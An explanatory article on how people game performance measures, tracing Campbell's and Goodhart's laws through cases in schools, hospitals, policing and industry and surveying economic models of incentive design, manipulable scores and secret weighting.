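# Whether People Game the Measures They Are Judged By, and Whether Any Evaluation Can Resist It

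## What gaming an evaluation means, and the laws of Campbell and Goodhart

Governments, employers and funding bodies judge a great deal of work by numbers. Education ministries rank schools by examination results, health services set hospitals a maximum waiting time, police chiefs compare districts by the share of crimes solved, and universities count their researchers' publications. Some people respond to being judged this way by doing the job better. Others improve the number in ways that do nothing for pupils, patients or victims of crime, which is usually called gaming. Doubts about judging public services by numbers go back at least to the 1930s, but two short statements from the 1970s, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, have become the standard references. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart offered his law as settling whether rewarding a number can ever work, though people often quote the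 laws as if they did.

### The basic terms

The *evaluator* is whoever sets the measure and attaches rewards or penalties to it, such as a ministry or a head office. The *measure* is the number or rating the evaluator uses to judge people. The *goal* is what the evaluator wants, such as learning or health, and the measure only partly captures it. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) gives the example of an emergency department, where the goal is the patients' wellbeing and waiting time matters because long waits put that wellbeing at risk. The *stakes* are the rewards and penalties that depend on the measure, from a bonus or a place in a published ranking to dismissal.

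*Gaming* means raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal, whatever the motive and whether or not it breaks the rules. A teacher who spends the spring drilling pupils on the format of last year's exam breaks no rule and may believe this is good teaching, but it is still gaming if the pupils learn only the format. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) similarly argues that measurement in British public services can have damaging results even when everyone involved has the best intentions.

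Real improvement is a rise in the measure matched by progress toward the goal. It often occurs alongside gaming. A hospital under pressure over waiting times may both hire more nurses and falsify its records, and the published figure reflects both. In schools, *score inflation* is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the learning they stand for. Outsiders can rarely see this gap. The BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* says that when a hospital reports meeting its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four outcomes has occurred. Only one of the four is that all is well in every part of the service, measured or not.

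Honest error is also different from gaming. Clerks mistype, instruments drift, and a school has a bad year because influenza went round in examination week. Psychologists distinguish variable error, which scatters in both directions, from constant error, or bias, which leans one way. Campbell discussed this distinction in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Gaming produces bias, but honest work can too. American census-takers of the time missed many young black men, though missing them raised nobody's score. A bias suggests gaming when it favours the people being judged and grows as the stakes grow.

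### The forms gaming takes

In *effort diversion*, people shift work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. In a 1956 article on performance measures, summarised by the accounting professor James R. Martin, V. F. Ridgway described production managers who achieved real output but let their machines wear down, because they were so intent on monthly output records that they neglected repairs and maintenance.

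*Selection of cases* means improving results by choosing whom to serve, test or count. *Notes on Targeting* observes that when the target is a number of operations, surgeons tend to do many simple ones instead of a single long and complex one. *Threshold effects* appear wherever the stakes depend on a pass mark or a time limit. People concentrate their effort, or alter records, in cases just around the line. A teacher whose school must get 60% of pupils through an examination gives extra lessons to those a few marks short, but not to those who are certain to pass or have no hope of passing.

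*Reclassification* changes the category in which work is counted, but not the work itself. Some hospitals have kept patients in ambulances to delay the start of the official waiting time; the patients wait just as long, but their time in the ambulance is not counted. *Shifting results in time* moves work, or the recording of it, into whichever period suits the person being judged. The factory managers Ridgway described had a monthly quota to fill, so near the end of the month they turned to the easy orders, regardless of which customers had ordered first. *Falsification* is recording results that did not occur, as when a cleaner signs the hourly check sheet on a washroom door for checks that nobody made.

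Some of these forms do more harm than others. Pupils near the pass mark who get extra lessons do learn something, and whether the school as a whole gains depends on what the other pupils lose. The cleaner's signature brings no such benefit. One act can also combine several forms, as when Ridgway's managers chose easy cases and pulled them forward.

### Campbell's law and its two claims

Donald Campbell was an American social psychologist who spent much of his career developing methods for finding out whether public programmes work. He favoured measurement, and randomised experiments above all. His 1976 paper mostly lists technical obstacles to such evaluation. The law he is now remembered for appears near the end, in a passage on the corruption of indicators.

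Campbell stated his law in one sentence but called it "these two laws". The first is that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that this reliance makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Either can happen without the other. If police officers record burglaries as lesser offences, the crime figures become false even though patrols go on as before. A factory judged by tonnage might report its output of nails accurately but make them all too big to use.

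Campbell said his laws held "at least" for the United States, and that he took his evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal". The anecdotes vary a good deal in strength.

Campbell's opening case compares votes with census counts in Chicago. There were elaborate precautions around the voting and very few around the census, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before he wrote. They had even neglected for decades their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count. But Campbell relied on the reputations of the two figures and gave no estimate of the error in either.

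Campbell's example of police *clearance rates*, the proportion of crimes solved, drew on fieldwork that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick described in 1966. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers distorted it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, and there was no independent list of complaints to check against. The pressure also corrupted justice through plea bargaining, in which a suspect pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. A burglar caught in the act could shorten his sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that many such burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. Campbell added that President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly changed the crime statistics, through under-recording and downgrading of offences. Later researchers could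 test this kind of claim against police records on a larger scale.

Campbell called a "performance contracting" experiment in Texarkana around 1970 a very clear-cut illustration of the problem. Private contractors used teaching machines to teach children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal *was* a higher score on that one test. Most observers found this scandalous, but the defence fairly described what the contract rewarded, so calling the practice gaming depends on distinguishing the measure from the goal. Campbell also passed on rumours of subtler methods in such programmes. Staff could give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look large. Or they could admit only the lowest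 scorers, some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better next time without any teaching, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Campbell thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lose this value once scores become the aim of the teaching.

Campbell cites studies of Soviet industry from the 1950s as evidence that the problem extended beyond the United States. The value, weight and number of goods a factory produced had all been useful summaries of its productivity before planners made them official targets. Factories judged by value kept making a single product to avoid the interruption of retooling. A nail factory made its largest nails when it was judged by weight and its smallest when it was judged by number. Each measure distorted production in a different way. Campbell also cites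 an American employment office where the same thing happened. Staff judged by the number of cases they handled held quick, ineffective interviews, while staff judged by the number of people they placed in work concentrated on those who were easiest to place, a practice known as "creaming".

The Vietnam "body count" had a similar history. American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties had been impossible to verify and unbelievably large, so officials introduced a stricter measure, a count of bodies left on the battlefield. The army then used it to rate individual units, and having bodies to count became a military objective in itself. Campbell also attributed Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to the pressure to produce bodies, but he cited no source for that claim, and the anecdote is not enough to support it.

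The paper includes all these cases because something had gone wrong. They show that both kinds of corruption occur in very different institutions, but not how often. Campbell also gives a partial exception. He names the cost-of-living index among the statistics that American decision-makers already relied on, and a few pages later lists it among the indicators that "seem relatively immune to distortion". A likely reason is that the officials who collect the prices gain nothing from a high or low figure.

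### Goodhart, Strathern and the question of priority

Charles Goodhart's law began in central banking. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply, and each targeted the definition of money that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

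In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports an interview in which he reflects that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles. The economist Robert Lucas argued at about the same time that a change in policy changes the behaviour of the people subject to it, and in the 2018 account Goodhart accepts that this is the core of his law as well. But he thinks his own version covers more, because authorities that have set a target also want to show that it has been met. They can therefore have a stake in the gaming, and may adjust their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice. Governments can also be the ones judged, and Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* applies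 the law to the state's own accounts.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the best-known wording more than twenty years later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her essay on the spread of audit in British universities, and follows a similar formula that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as everybody increasingly expects them to get one. She also raised a concern close to Campbell's about the work itself, writing that audit has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

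Strathern's sentence is much stronger than either of the older laws. Campbell wrote that the more a measure is used, the more pressure it comes under, and Goodhart described a tendency, but Strathern wrote that the measure stops being good. Read literally, her sentence would mean that a single gamed result spoils a measure entirely, and none of the evidence these three writers offered supports that.

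Campbell has the better claim to priority. He gave a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Jeff Rodamar, who argued the case for Campbell in 2018, traces versions of the idea back to 1969. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) treats the two laws as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier. The observation is older than both. Ridgway made it in 1956, and according to *Holding Accountability to Account*, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon concluded in a 1938 book on city services that numerical measures of performance were mostly unsuitable for such work.

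### How a measure can fail when nobody games it

Ridley and Simon's objections did not depend on anyone behaving badly. Public services have several purposes, and weighing them against one another takes judgement. When one city does better than another, nobody can be sure whether effort or easier conditions made the difference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later described this sort of failure more formally. It identifies four mechanisms by which a measure and a goal diverge once somebody selects by the measure or acts on it, only one of which requires a second party with aims of its own.

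The simplest variant is *regressional*. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. An evaluator who selects the highest values of M selects for both high quality and good luck. If luck and true quality follow bell curves with the same spread, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above it in true quality. Its score will probably fall the next year, and a suspicious evaluator may mistake the fall for evidence of earlier cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no choice of measure avoids this effect, since every inexact measure contains some noise.

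The *extremal* mechanism operates when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule linking recorded wind speed to damage works on ordinary days but fails in a storm. In the *causal* mechanism, the evaluator's own action changes the relationship. Two tests may agree closely because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher then trains everyone in test-taking, that skill no longer separates the pupils, and the two sets of scores are likely to agree less than before, though the pupils may be no worse off.

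The *adversarial* mechanism is the one that involves gaming, and Manheim and Garrabrant include both Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in it. The cobra effect is named after a story they treat as possibly legendary: the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them.

A weakened link between measure and goal therefore does not by itself prove gaming. The link would still be weakened if everyone in the workforce were perfectly honest, because the measure would still be noisy and limited.

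### Campbell's remedies and Ridgway's doubt

Campbell thought the corruption of indicators was one of the main problems in evaluating social programmes, and he expected it to get worse as evaluation spread. In Texarkana an outside evaluator had exposed the teaching of test answers, and in a later contracting scheme the Seattle teachers' union had acted as watchdog. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such discoveries come about and to build the same features into institutions. The modern equivalent is the *audit*, an independent check of a reported result, on all cases or on a sample. He also wanted researchers to study the indicators that had stayed sound. Separately, he proposed evaluating programmes but refusing to evaluate the individuals who run or use them, which amounts to lowering the stakes. He thought this was morally right, but admitted that cowardice was also a reason, since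 people whose careers are in danger can sabotage the evaluation.

He also suggested using several indicators, all recognised as imperfect. Elsewhere in the paper he argued that evaluators should collect the judgements of staff, clients and observers too, and treat the numbers as suspect wherever they disagree with those judgements, until somebody has explained the discrepancy. An evaluation that combines several measures, or measures with human judgement, is a *mixed assessment*.

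Campbell noted that Ridgway disagreed on this point. As Martin summarises the argument, when there are several separate measures, people must work out whether extra effort on one will help the organisation or do more harm elsewhere. People can also relieve pressure on one measure by slackening on another. A composite score, which adds the measures together with fixed weights, reduces the temptation to trade them off. But Ridgway reported that a composite in the US Air Force had brought tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. His evidence is as anecdotal as Campbell's and mainly concerns confusion and strain. It does not establish whether people find several measures harder to game than one.

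Lowering the stakes may not fully solve the problem. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, the most quoted point in Ridgway's article is that people tend to read even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If so, they will divert some effort toward the measure even when no reward is attached.

### Three tests of resistance to gaming

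*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of English health care, says that governing by targets assumes that a part can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter. An evaluation resists gaming to the extent that it does not need the second assumption. This involves three tests, which an evaluation can pass or fail separately.

One question is whether the measure stays informative after the evaluator attaches stakes to it, so that people with better results still, on the whole, achieve more of the goal. In schools the usual check is a *low-stakes comparison test*, a second test of the same skills with no consequences attached. Researchers report the results in *standard deviations* (SD), where one SD is the typical distance of a score from the average. If scores rise by 0.3 SD on the test that counts and by 0.1 SD on the comparison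 test, the difference of 0.2 SD suggests score inflation. That difference may overstate the inflation, because pupils try less hard when nothing depends on the result and because no two tests cover quite the same material.

Another test is whether the goal improves on balance, after subtracting any losses in unmeasured work. The result should be compared with what would have happened without the stakes, not with an ideal service. An evaluation can pass this test even as its measure becomes less reliable. For example, if a hospital cuts waiting times by one month but reports a fall of two months, the figure is wrong, but patients are still better off, provided their care has not suffered in other ways.

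The last test is whether falsification stays rare. This needs a separate test because invented results can do direct harm, as when a doctor relies on a check that nobody carried out, and because honest staff lose out to colleagues who invent results. Audits suit this test best, since an auditor can compare an entry in the books with the thing it describes. But an auditor could weigh the Soviet nail factory's output and find every figure correct while the country was still short of usable nails.

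## Models of why a rewarded measure misdirects effort and loses information

Economists have modeled misdirected effort, like that of the Soviet nail factory, mathematically since the early 1990s. More recent models concern a second harm, the loss of information, and either harm can occur without the other. Banks, colleges and search engines use measures mainly to tell people or websites apart. Once some of those people or sites game a measure, a high score may reflect quality or only skill at gaming.

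### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Economists in the 1980s treated performance pay as a trade-off between effort and risk. A bonus makes people work harder but also makes their pay depend partly on luck, so the theory implied that employers should pay a bonus in nearly every job and make it smaller where the measure is noisier. Yet many employees earned a fixed wage, even in jobs with good measures of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explained this by dropping the assumption that a job consists of a single task.

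Their contract is a straight line. The worker receives w = s + bx, where s is a salary, x is the measured result (effort plus luck) and b is the bonus rate. With only one task, the best bonus rate is

b = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²)

Here B′ is the value to the evaluator of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. There is no reason in this formula to prefer a fixed wage. If the measure is perfectly accurate, σ² is zero and b equals B′, so the worker receives the full value of any additional effort.

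Holmstrom and Milgrom then add a second task that nobody can measure. Their example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests capture, and curiosity and creative thinking, which tests do not. Even with a perfectly accurate test of basic skills, the best bonus rate becomes

b = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of more effort on the tested and untested tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes further work on the other more burdensome, and C₂₂ is how much work on the untested task makes further work on that same task more burdensome. Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the bonus rate should be 1. If they compete, the rate should be 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and 0.1 when C₁₂ is 0.9. The evaluator cannot reward the untested task, so the only way to encourage it is to pay less for the work that competes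 with it.

The formula also covers the opposite case, in which teaching the basics makes it easier to teach reasoning and C₁₂ is negative. When C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5, higher than if the second task did not exist. Supporters and opponents of test-based pay therefore disagree partly about the factual question of whether the two kinds of teaching compete or help each other.

A fixed wage is best in an extreme case that rests on two further assumptions. The worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. The worker also willingly does a certain amount of work without a bonus and, being indifferent about the division, follows the evaluator's wishes. Suppose a teacher willingly works 10 hours, and the goal is the product of the hours spent on the two tasks, so that neither is worth anything without the other. On a fixed wage, the teacher spends 5 hours on each task, and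 the result is 25. A bonus for the tested task gets the teacher to work 2 more hours, but it also makes every hour on the untested task a loss of income. The teacher therefore spends all 12 hours on the tested task, which raises the measure from 5 to 12 and reduces the result to 0.

A smaller bonus would not help, since any positive rate would lead an indifferent teacher to put all their effort into the tested task. A more accurate measure would not help either, because the example already assumes that the evaluator can count the tested hours exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the result even for workers who do not mind risk.

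If the goal were the *sum* of the hours rather than their product, the bonus would raise it from 10 to 12. Most jobs presumably lie between the two, and the case for a fixed wage is strongest where the unmeasured part of the work is essential.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use home building as an illustration. Delays are common and disruptive, yet homeowners rarely write a bonus for finishing on time into the contract, while commercial clients often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom favour the explanation that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a contractor who hurries cannot easily cut corners. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would void a deadline.

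Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on the American electronics industry, which had found that the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. Their other example is fast food, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, but managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to look after it, which makes a strong short-term incentive safer. Both patterns fit the theory, but they were chosen as illustrations, and other theories of the firm might explain them too.

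Evaluators can also change the job or whom they appoint to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the rest to another whose pay varies less with results. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows that investors may do best with a manager who cares more than they do about the badly measured goal, such as social impact. A strong profit bonus offsets this manager's leanings, but would distort the decisions of a manager who shared the investors' priorities. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and rejects the more obvious remedy of raising the reward for the badly measured task, because that would encourage more gaming.

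### When the measure and the goal point in different directions

A bonus can misdirect effort even when tasks don't compete for time. The economist George Baker made this point in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), and in later work, including a 2002 article, he described the problem as an angle between two arrows. Gibbons (2001) gives a simple version in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. A worker can take two actions, in amounts a₁ and a₂. The goal is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each plus some luck. The worker's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so neither action makes the other harder. The pairs f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) are the two arrows, and θ is the angle between them.

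At a bonus rate b, the worker increases each action until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Effort therefore follows the measure's arrow. The bonus rate determines how far it goes, but cannot turn it towards the goal. The surplus, meaning the value of the goal minus the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g| is the length of the arrow g. It is greatest when

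b = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ

If the evaluator could reward the goal directly, the surplus would be ½|f|². The best bonus on the measure yields a share cos²θ of that surplus. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derived this squared form from Baker's cosine. The share is 97% when θ is 10 degrees, half at 45 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees. The length of g does not matter, because if it doubles, the evaluator can halve the bonus rate to compensate.

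Until 1992, for example, the American retailer Sears paid its mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. Let a₁ be useful repairs and a₂ unnecessary ones, with f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so the second action is pure gaming. An employer who could recognise useful repairs would get a₁ = 1 at a cost of ½, for a surplus of ½. Under a bonus at rate b, the mechanic does b of each. The goal is then b, the cost is b², and the surplus is b − b². A rate of 1, which would be right for a perfect measure, produces no surplus, the same as paying no bonus. The best rate is ½, which yields a surplus of ¼, so even the best contract loses half the possible surplus.

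In this example, half of the measured performance is gaming at any bonus rate, but a rate of b = ½ is still better than no bonus. Evidence that half the reported gains were spurious would therefore justify a low bonus rate, but not a rate of zero. The conclusion changes if gaming does direct harm, as it did to Sears customers. If each unnecessary repair destroys half as much value as a useful one creates, the best bonus achieves only an eighth of the possible surplus.

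Neglect of unmeasured work can lose as much surplus as pure gaming. With f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), both actions matter but the measure covers only the first. The angle is again 45 degrees, and the scheme again loses half the surplus. But the best rate is now 1, because in this version rewarding the first action takes nothing away from the second. An evaluator therefore cannot work out how large the bonus should be from the angle alone.

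The achievable share also depends on how easy gaming is. Budde's more general formula allows one action to take more effort than another. If the gaming action in the repair example takes c times as much effort as useful work, the achievable share is c/(1 + c). This is half when c is 1, a little over 9% when c is 0.1, and 90% when c is 9. In these terms, an audit helps by making gaming harder.

Budde also shows that the angle between the arrows can mislead when tasks interact. If each action in the repair example makes the other easier, to a degree he specifies, the share rises from one half to three quarters, because the ideal worker would then do some of the second action anyway and less of it is waste. If each makes the other harder to the same degree, the share falls to a third. The comparison that matters is between the effort people make under the bonus and the effort the evaluator would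 ideally want.

Gibbons uses Baker's model to argue against the common practice of choosing the measure most closely correlated with the goal. A division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, but a manager with a large bonus tied to earnings could still neglect investments that take years to pay off. A strong correlation in data from before anyone's pay depended on the measure therefore does not establish that rewarding it would be safe.

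Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) point out in *Formal Measures in Informal Management* that an evaluator can also pay for a better measure. In the repair example, suppose inspections reduced the credit for an unnecessary repair from 1 to 0.2. The achievable share would rise from 50% to 96% and the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.48, so the inspections would be worthwhile if they cost less than 0.23.

### How gaming makes scores less informative

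Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, set aside the question of motivating people. Their evaluator wants only to match each decision to the quality of the person concerned, as when a bank sets an interest rate or a college awards a scholarship. A person's quality, η (eta), is what they call the *natural action*: the score the person would get if nothing depended on it. People also differ in *gaming ability*, γ (gamma), which covers skill, resources and willingness to game. The evaluator announces a rule that gives each person β times the score, plus a constant. People respond with a score of

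x = η + mβγ

The weight β is how strongly the decision depends on the score, and m reflects how easy the score is to manipulate or how much is at stake. People would respond this way if they weighed the benefit of a better decision against a burden that rises with the square of the boost they give their score. For a website, η is its relevance to a search and γ is its owner's skill at tailoring pages to the ranking formula. The more the formula relies on the page's text, the more such tailoring helps the site's ranking.

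A worked case shows what follows. Let η and γ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let m = 1. Setting the mean of γ to zero does no harm, because the evaluator can subtract the average boost from everybody's score and only the differences between people remain. The error in a decision is then β(η + βγ) − η, and the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from relying too little on the score and so treating good and bad candidates too similarly. The second is the loss from letting gaming ability affect decisions. It rises steeply with β because a higher β makes people game more and gives each gamed point more weight.

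| Rule | Weight β | Error from underuse, (1 − β)² | Error from gaming, β⁴ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |

The naive evaluator studies scores from before anything depended on them, finds that they match quality exactly, and sets β = 1. People then game the scores, and the evaluator's decisions are no better than if the scores had been ignored. The scores are still informative, since quality accounts for half of their variance and their correlation with quality is about 0.71. Strathern's sentence about targets would be misleading here, because most of the damage comes from the evaluator continuing to take the scores at face value.

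A more careful evaluator collects new data and estimates the relationship again. After a year at β = 1, the best weight for the new data is 0.5. People then game less, so the best weight rises to 0.8 the following year, then falls to about 0.61, then rises to 0.73. The process settles at about 0.68, where the weight in use is also the one that best fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this the *fixed point*. The loss there is 0.318, less than a third of the naive rule's.

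### Why the evaluator must commit to underusing the data

The evaluator can reduce the loss further, to 0.289, by using a weight of 0.59. At the fixed point the rule already makes the best use of the available scores, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm to the decisions. It also makes people game less, which improves the scores, and this gain outweighs the harm as long as the weight is not reduced too much.

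Once people have produced their scores expecting β = 0.59, a weight of about 0.74 would fit those scores better, and an evaluator who switched to it without warning would reduce the loss to about 0.258. But if people came to expect 0.74, they would game more and the loss would rise to about 0.370. The lower weight therefore works only if people believe the evaluator will keep to it, even when the data seem to justify a higher one.

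Competition makes it hard to commit to underusing data. A bank that did so with credit data would lose out to rivals that used the data fully, and Frankel and Kartik suggest that the same applies to colleges using admission tests. They infer that decisions may become less accurate as the market becomes more competitive. A dominant search engine or a government has more freedom to commit.

Underusing a score is different from ignoring it, which brings the loss back to 1 in the worked case. *The Test-Optional Puzzle* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2025) identifies broad assumptions under which a college that requires test scores does at least as well by its own standards as one that makes them optional, because the college can choose how much weight to give the scores. It also discusses other assumptions that could justify a test-optional policy.

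In the worked case, allowing for gaming reduces the loss by 0.68, and committing to the lower weight reduces it by only another 0.03. Commitment can matter far more when those best at gaming have the lowest quality, as in Frankel and Kartik's example of sellers who buy fake reviews and also cut corners on their products. If gaming ability and quality have a nearly perfect negative correlation, then for particular values of the model's other parameters, the fixed point is almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

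Frankel and Kartik's earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), shows that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game and less about how they would act with nothing at stake. Additional observers can raise the stakes, so showing them the same actions can leave the existing observers worse informed. If employers began to consult credit scores, for example, borrowers would have more reason to work on their scores, and lenders might learn less from them.

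### When gaming costs no information

In these models, gaming destroys information only when people differ in how much they game. If everyone has the same γ, each score rises by the same amount and the evaluator can subtract it. For example, if every school gains ten points by drilling its pupils for the exam, the ranking of schools does not change. The ranking also survives when better candidates find it easier to raise their scores, which is the standard assumption in the signalling models that followed Michael Spence's 1973 work. The hours of drill are still wasted, so a lot of effort can be misdirected even when no information is lost.

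But when a test has a maximum mark, strong and very strong candidates may bunch at the top, and the evaluator can no longer separate them. Even an intact ranking does not show that the scores themselves are accurate. A ministry that did not know about the ten points would still identify its best schools, but it would wrongly conclude that every school had improved.

Gaming ability is sometimes worth knowing about, because a student who prepares well for an entrance exam may also prepare well for university courses. Frankel and Kartik find that if the evaluator cares enough about this ability, the best committed weight is *above* the fixed point. With m = 1 and independent traits, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the evaluator is looking for.

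A natural experiment in Brazil suggests that higher stakes can make a measure more informative. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu compared similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The score gap between high- and low-income students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthier students paying for preparation. But the high-stakes scores also better predicted how students later did at college. One possible reason is that some students do not try on a test that has no consequences for them, which makes low-stakes scores noisier. The result is evidence against any general rule that higher stakes make a measure less informative, though predictive accuracy does not capture the harm of a wider income gap.

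### What the models cannot show about size

The losses of one half and 0.318 follow from numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The result in Baker's model depends on the angle θ, and to calculate it an evaluator would have to know how each action affects the goal. An evaluator who knew that could probably reward the goal more directly. In Frankel and Kartik's model, with independent traits, the best weight depends on the ratio mσ_γ/σ_η, which compares the spread in gaming with the spread in quality. The weight approaches 1 when this ratio is very small and 0 when it is very large, so the theory is compatible with trusting a score almost fully or hardly at all. Frankel and Kartik call their point "ultimately qualitative".

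The answers also depend on which effects of effort each model includes. Frankel and Kartik's evaluator does not care about the effort people spend on gaming. If that effort is counted as a loss, the weight should be lower still. If it is useful, as when preparing for a test teaches something, the weight should be higher and may exceed the fixed point.

All these rules are straight lines, but many real schemes have a threshold. Gibbons notes that a worker who reaches the threshold for a bonus early has no reason to continue, and that incentives under such a scheme change from day to day with the results so far. At the food company Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. A straight-line contract would have given them less reason to move earnings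 between years, so the simple models may understate gaming where a threshold decides the reward.

The models also treat honesty, if they include it at all, as part of the cost of gaming. A worker who would never falsify a record has a very large c, and even a badly designed bonus would be fairly safe in a workforce of such people. Only observation can show how common they are and whether high stakes change their behaviour.

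## Models of evaluations designed to resist gaming

An evaluator who expects people to game a published formula can hide part of it, pay people for outperforming one another, adjust scores for the expected gaming, or check results and punish people for false ones. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when each approach should succeed. Their answers depend heavily on what the evaluator knows about the people being judged and whether those people believe the evaluator's promises.

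### Keeping the weights secret

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the examiners would choose. Bevan and Hood recommended more randomness in judging English hospitals for the same reason. But people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept uncertainty, and the paper examines when secrecy is worth the extra pay.

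In one model, an employer can measure two tasks and wants a reasonable balance between them. Half the workers find the first task easier and the other half find the second easier, but only the worker knows which task is easier for them. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome as effort on the easier one.

If the employer publishes one rate for both tasks, each worker does only the easier one, even if the difference in difficulty is slight. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would correct this, but the employer does not know which task each worker finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts also fails, because a contract with extra pay for task 2, meant for workers who find it hard, appeals even more to those who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

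The employer can instead toss a coin to choose between two pay formulas, one favouring task 1 and the other favouring task 2 to the same degree. Workers must choose their effort without knowing which formula will apply. Pay depends on the toss for someone who does only one task, but not for someone who does equal amounts of both. A worker who dislikes risk therefore does more of the harder task to make their pay less uncertain.

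In a simple version, each formula pays a rate β for one task and nothing for the other. If r is the worker's dislike of risk, the gap between effort on the easier and harder tasks is

gap = ln λ / (rβ)

Suppose the harder task is 20% more burdensome and β is 1. With r = 4, the worker puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With r = 1, the split is 0.31 and 0.12, and if r falls below about 0.4, the worker drops the harder task altogether. Under a published contract that imposed the same overall burden, the worker would put 0.45 units into the easier task and none into the harder one.

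Random weights beat every published straight-line scheme in three situations, provided the employer cares enough about balance:

- workers differ only slightly in which task they find easier;
- workers strongly dislike risk, and the measures contain little luck;
- luck is small or affects both measures alike, so that resting most of the pay on one of them adds little risk.

In each of these limiting cases, the employer does almost as well as one who knew every worker's preference. Published weights are better than a coin toss when the employer already knows those preferences, when workers have none, or when they hardly mind risk. They are also better when workers' preference for one task is stronger than the employer's need for balance, because the coin toss then adds risk for too little benefit.

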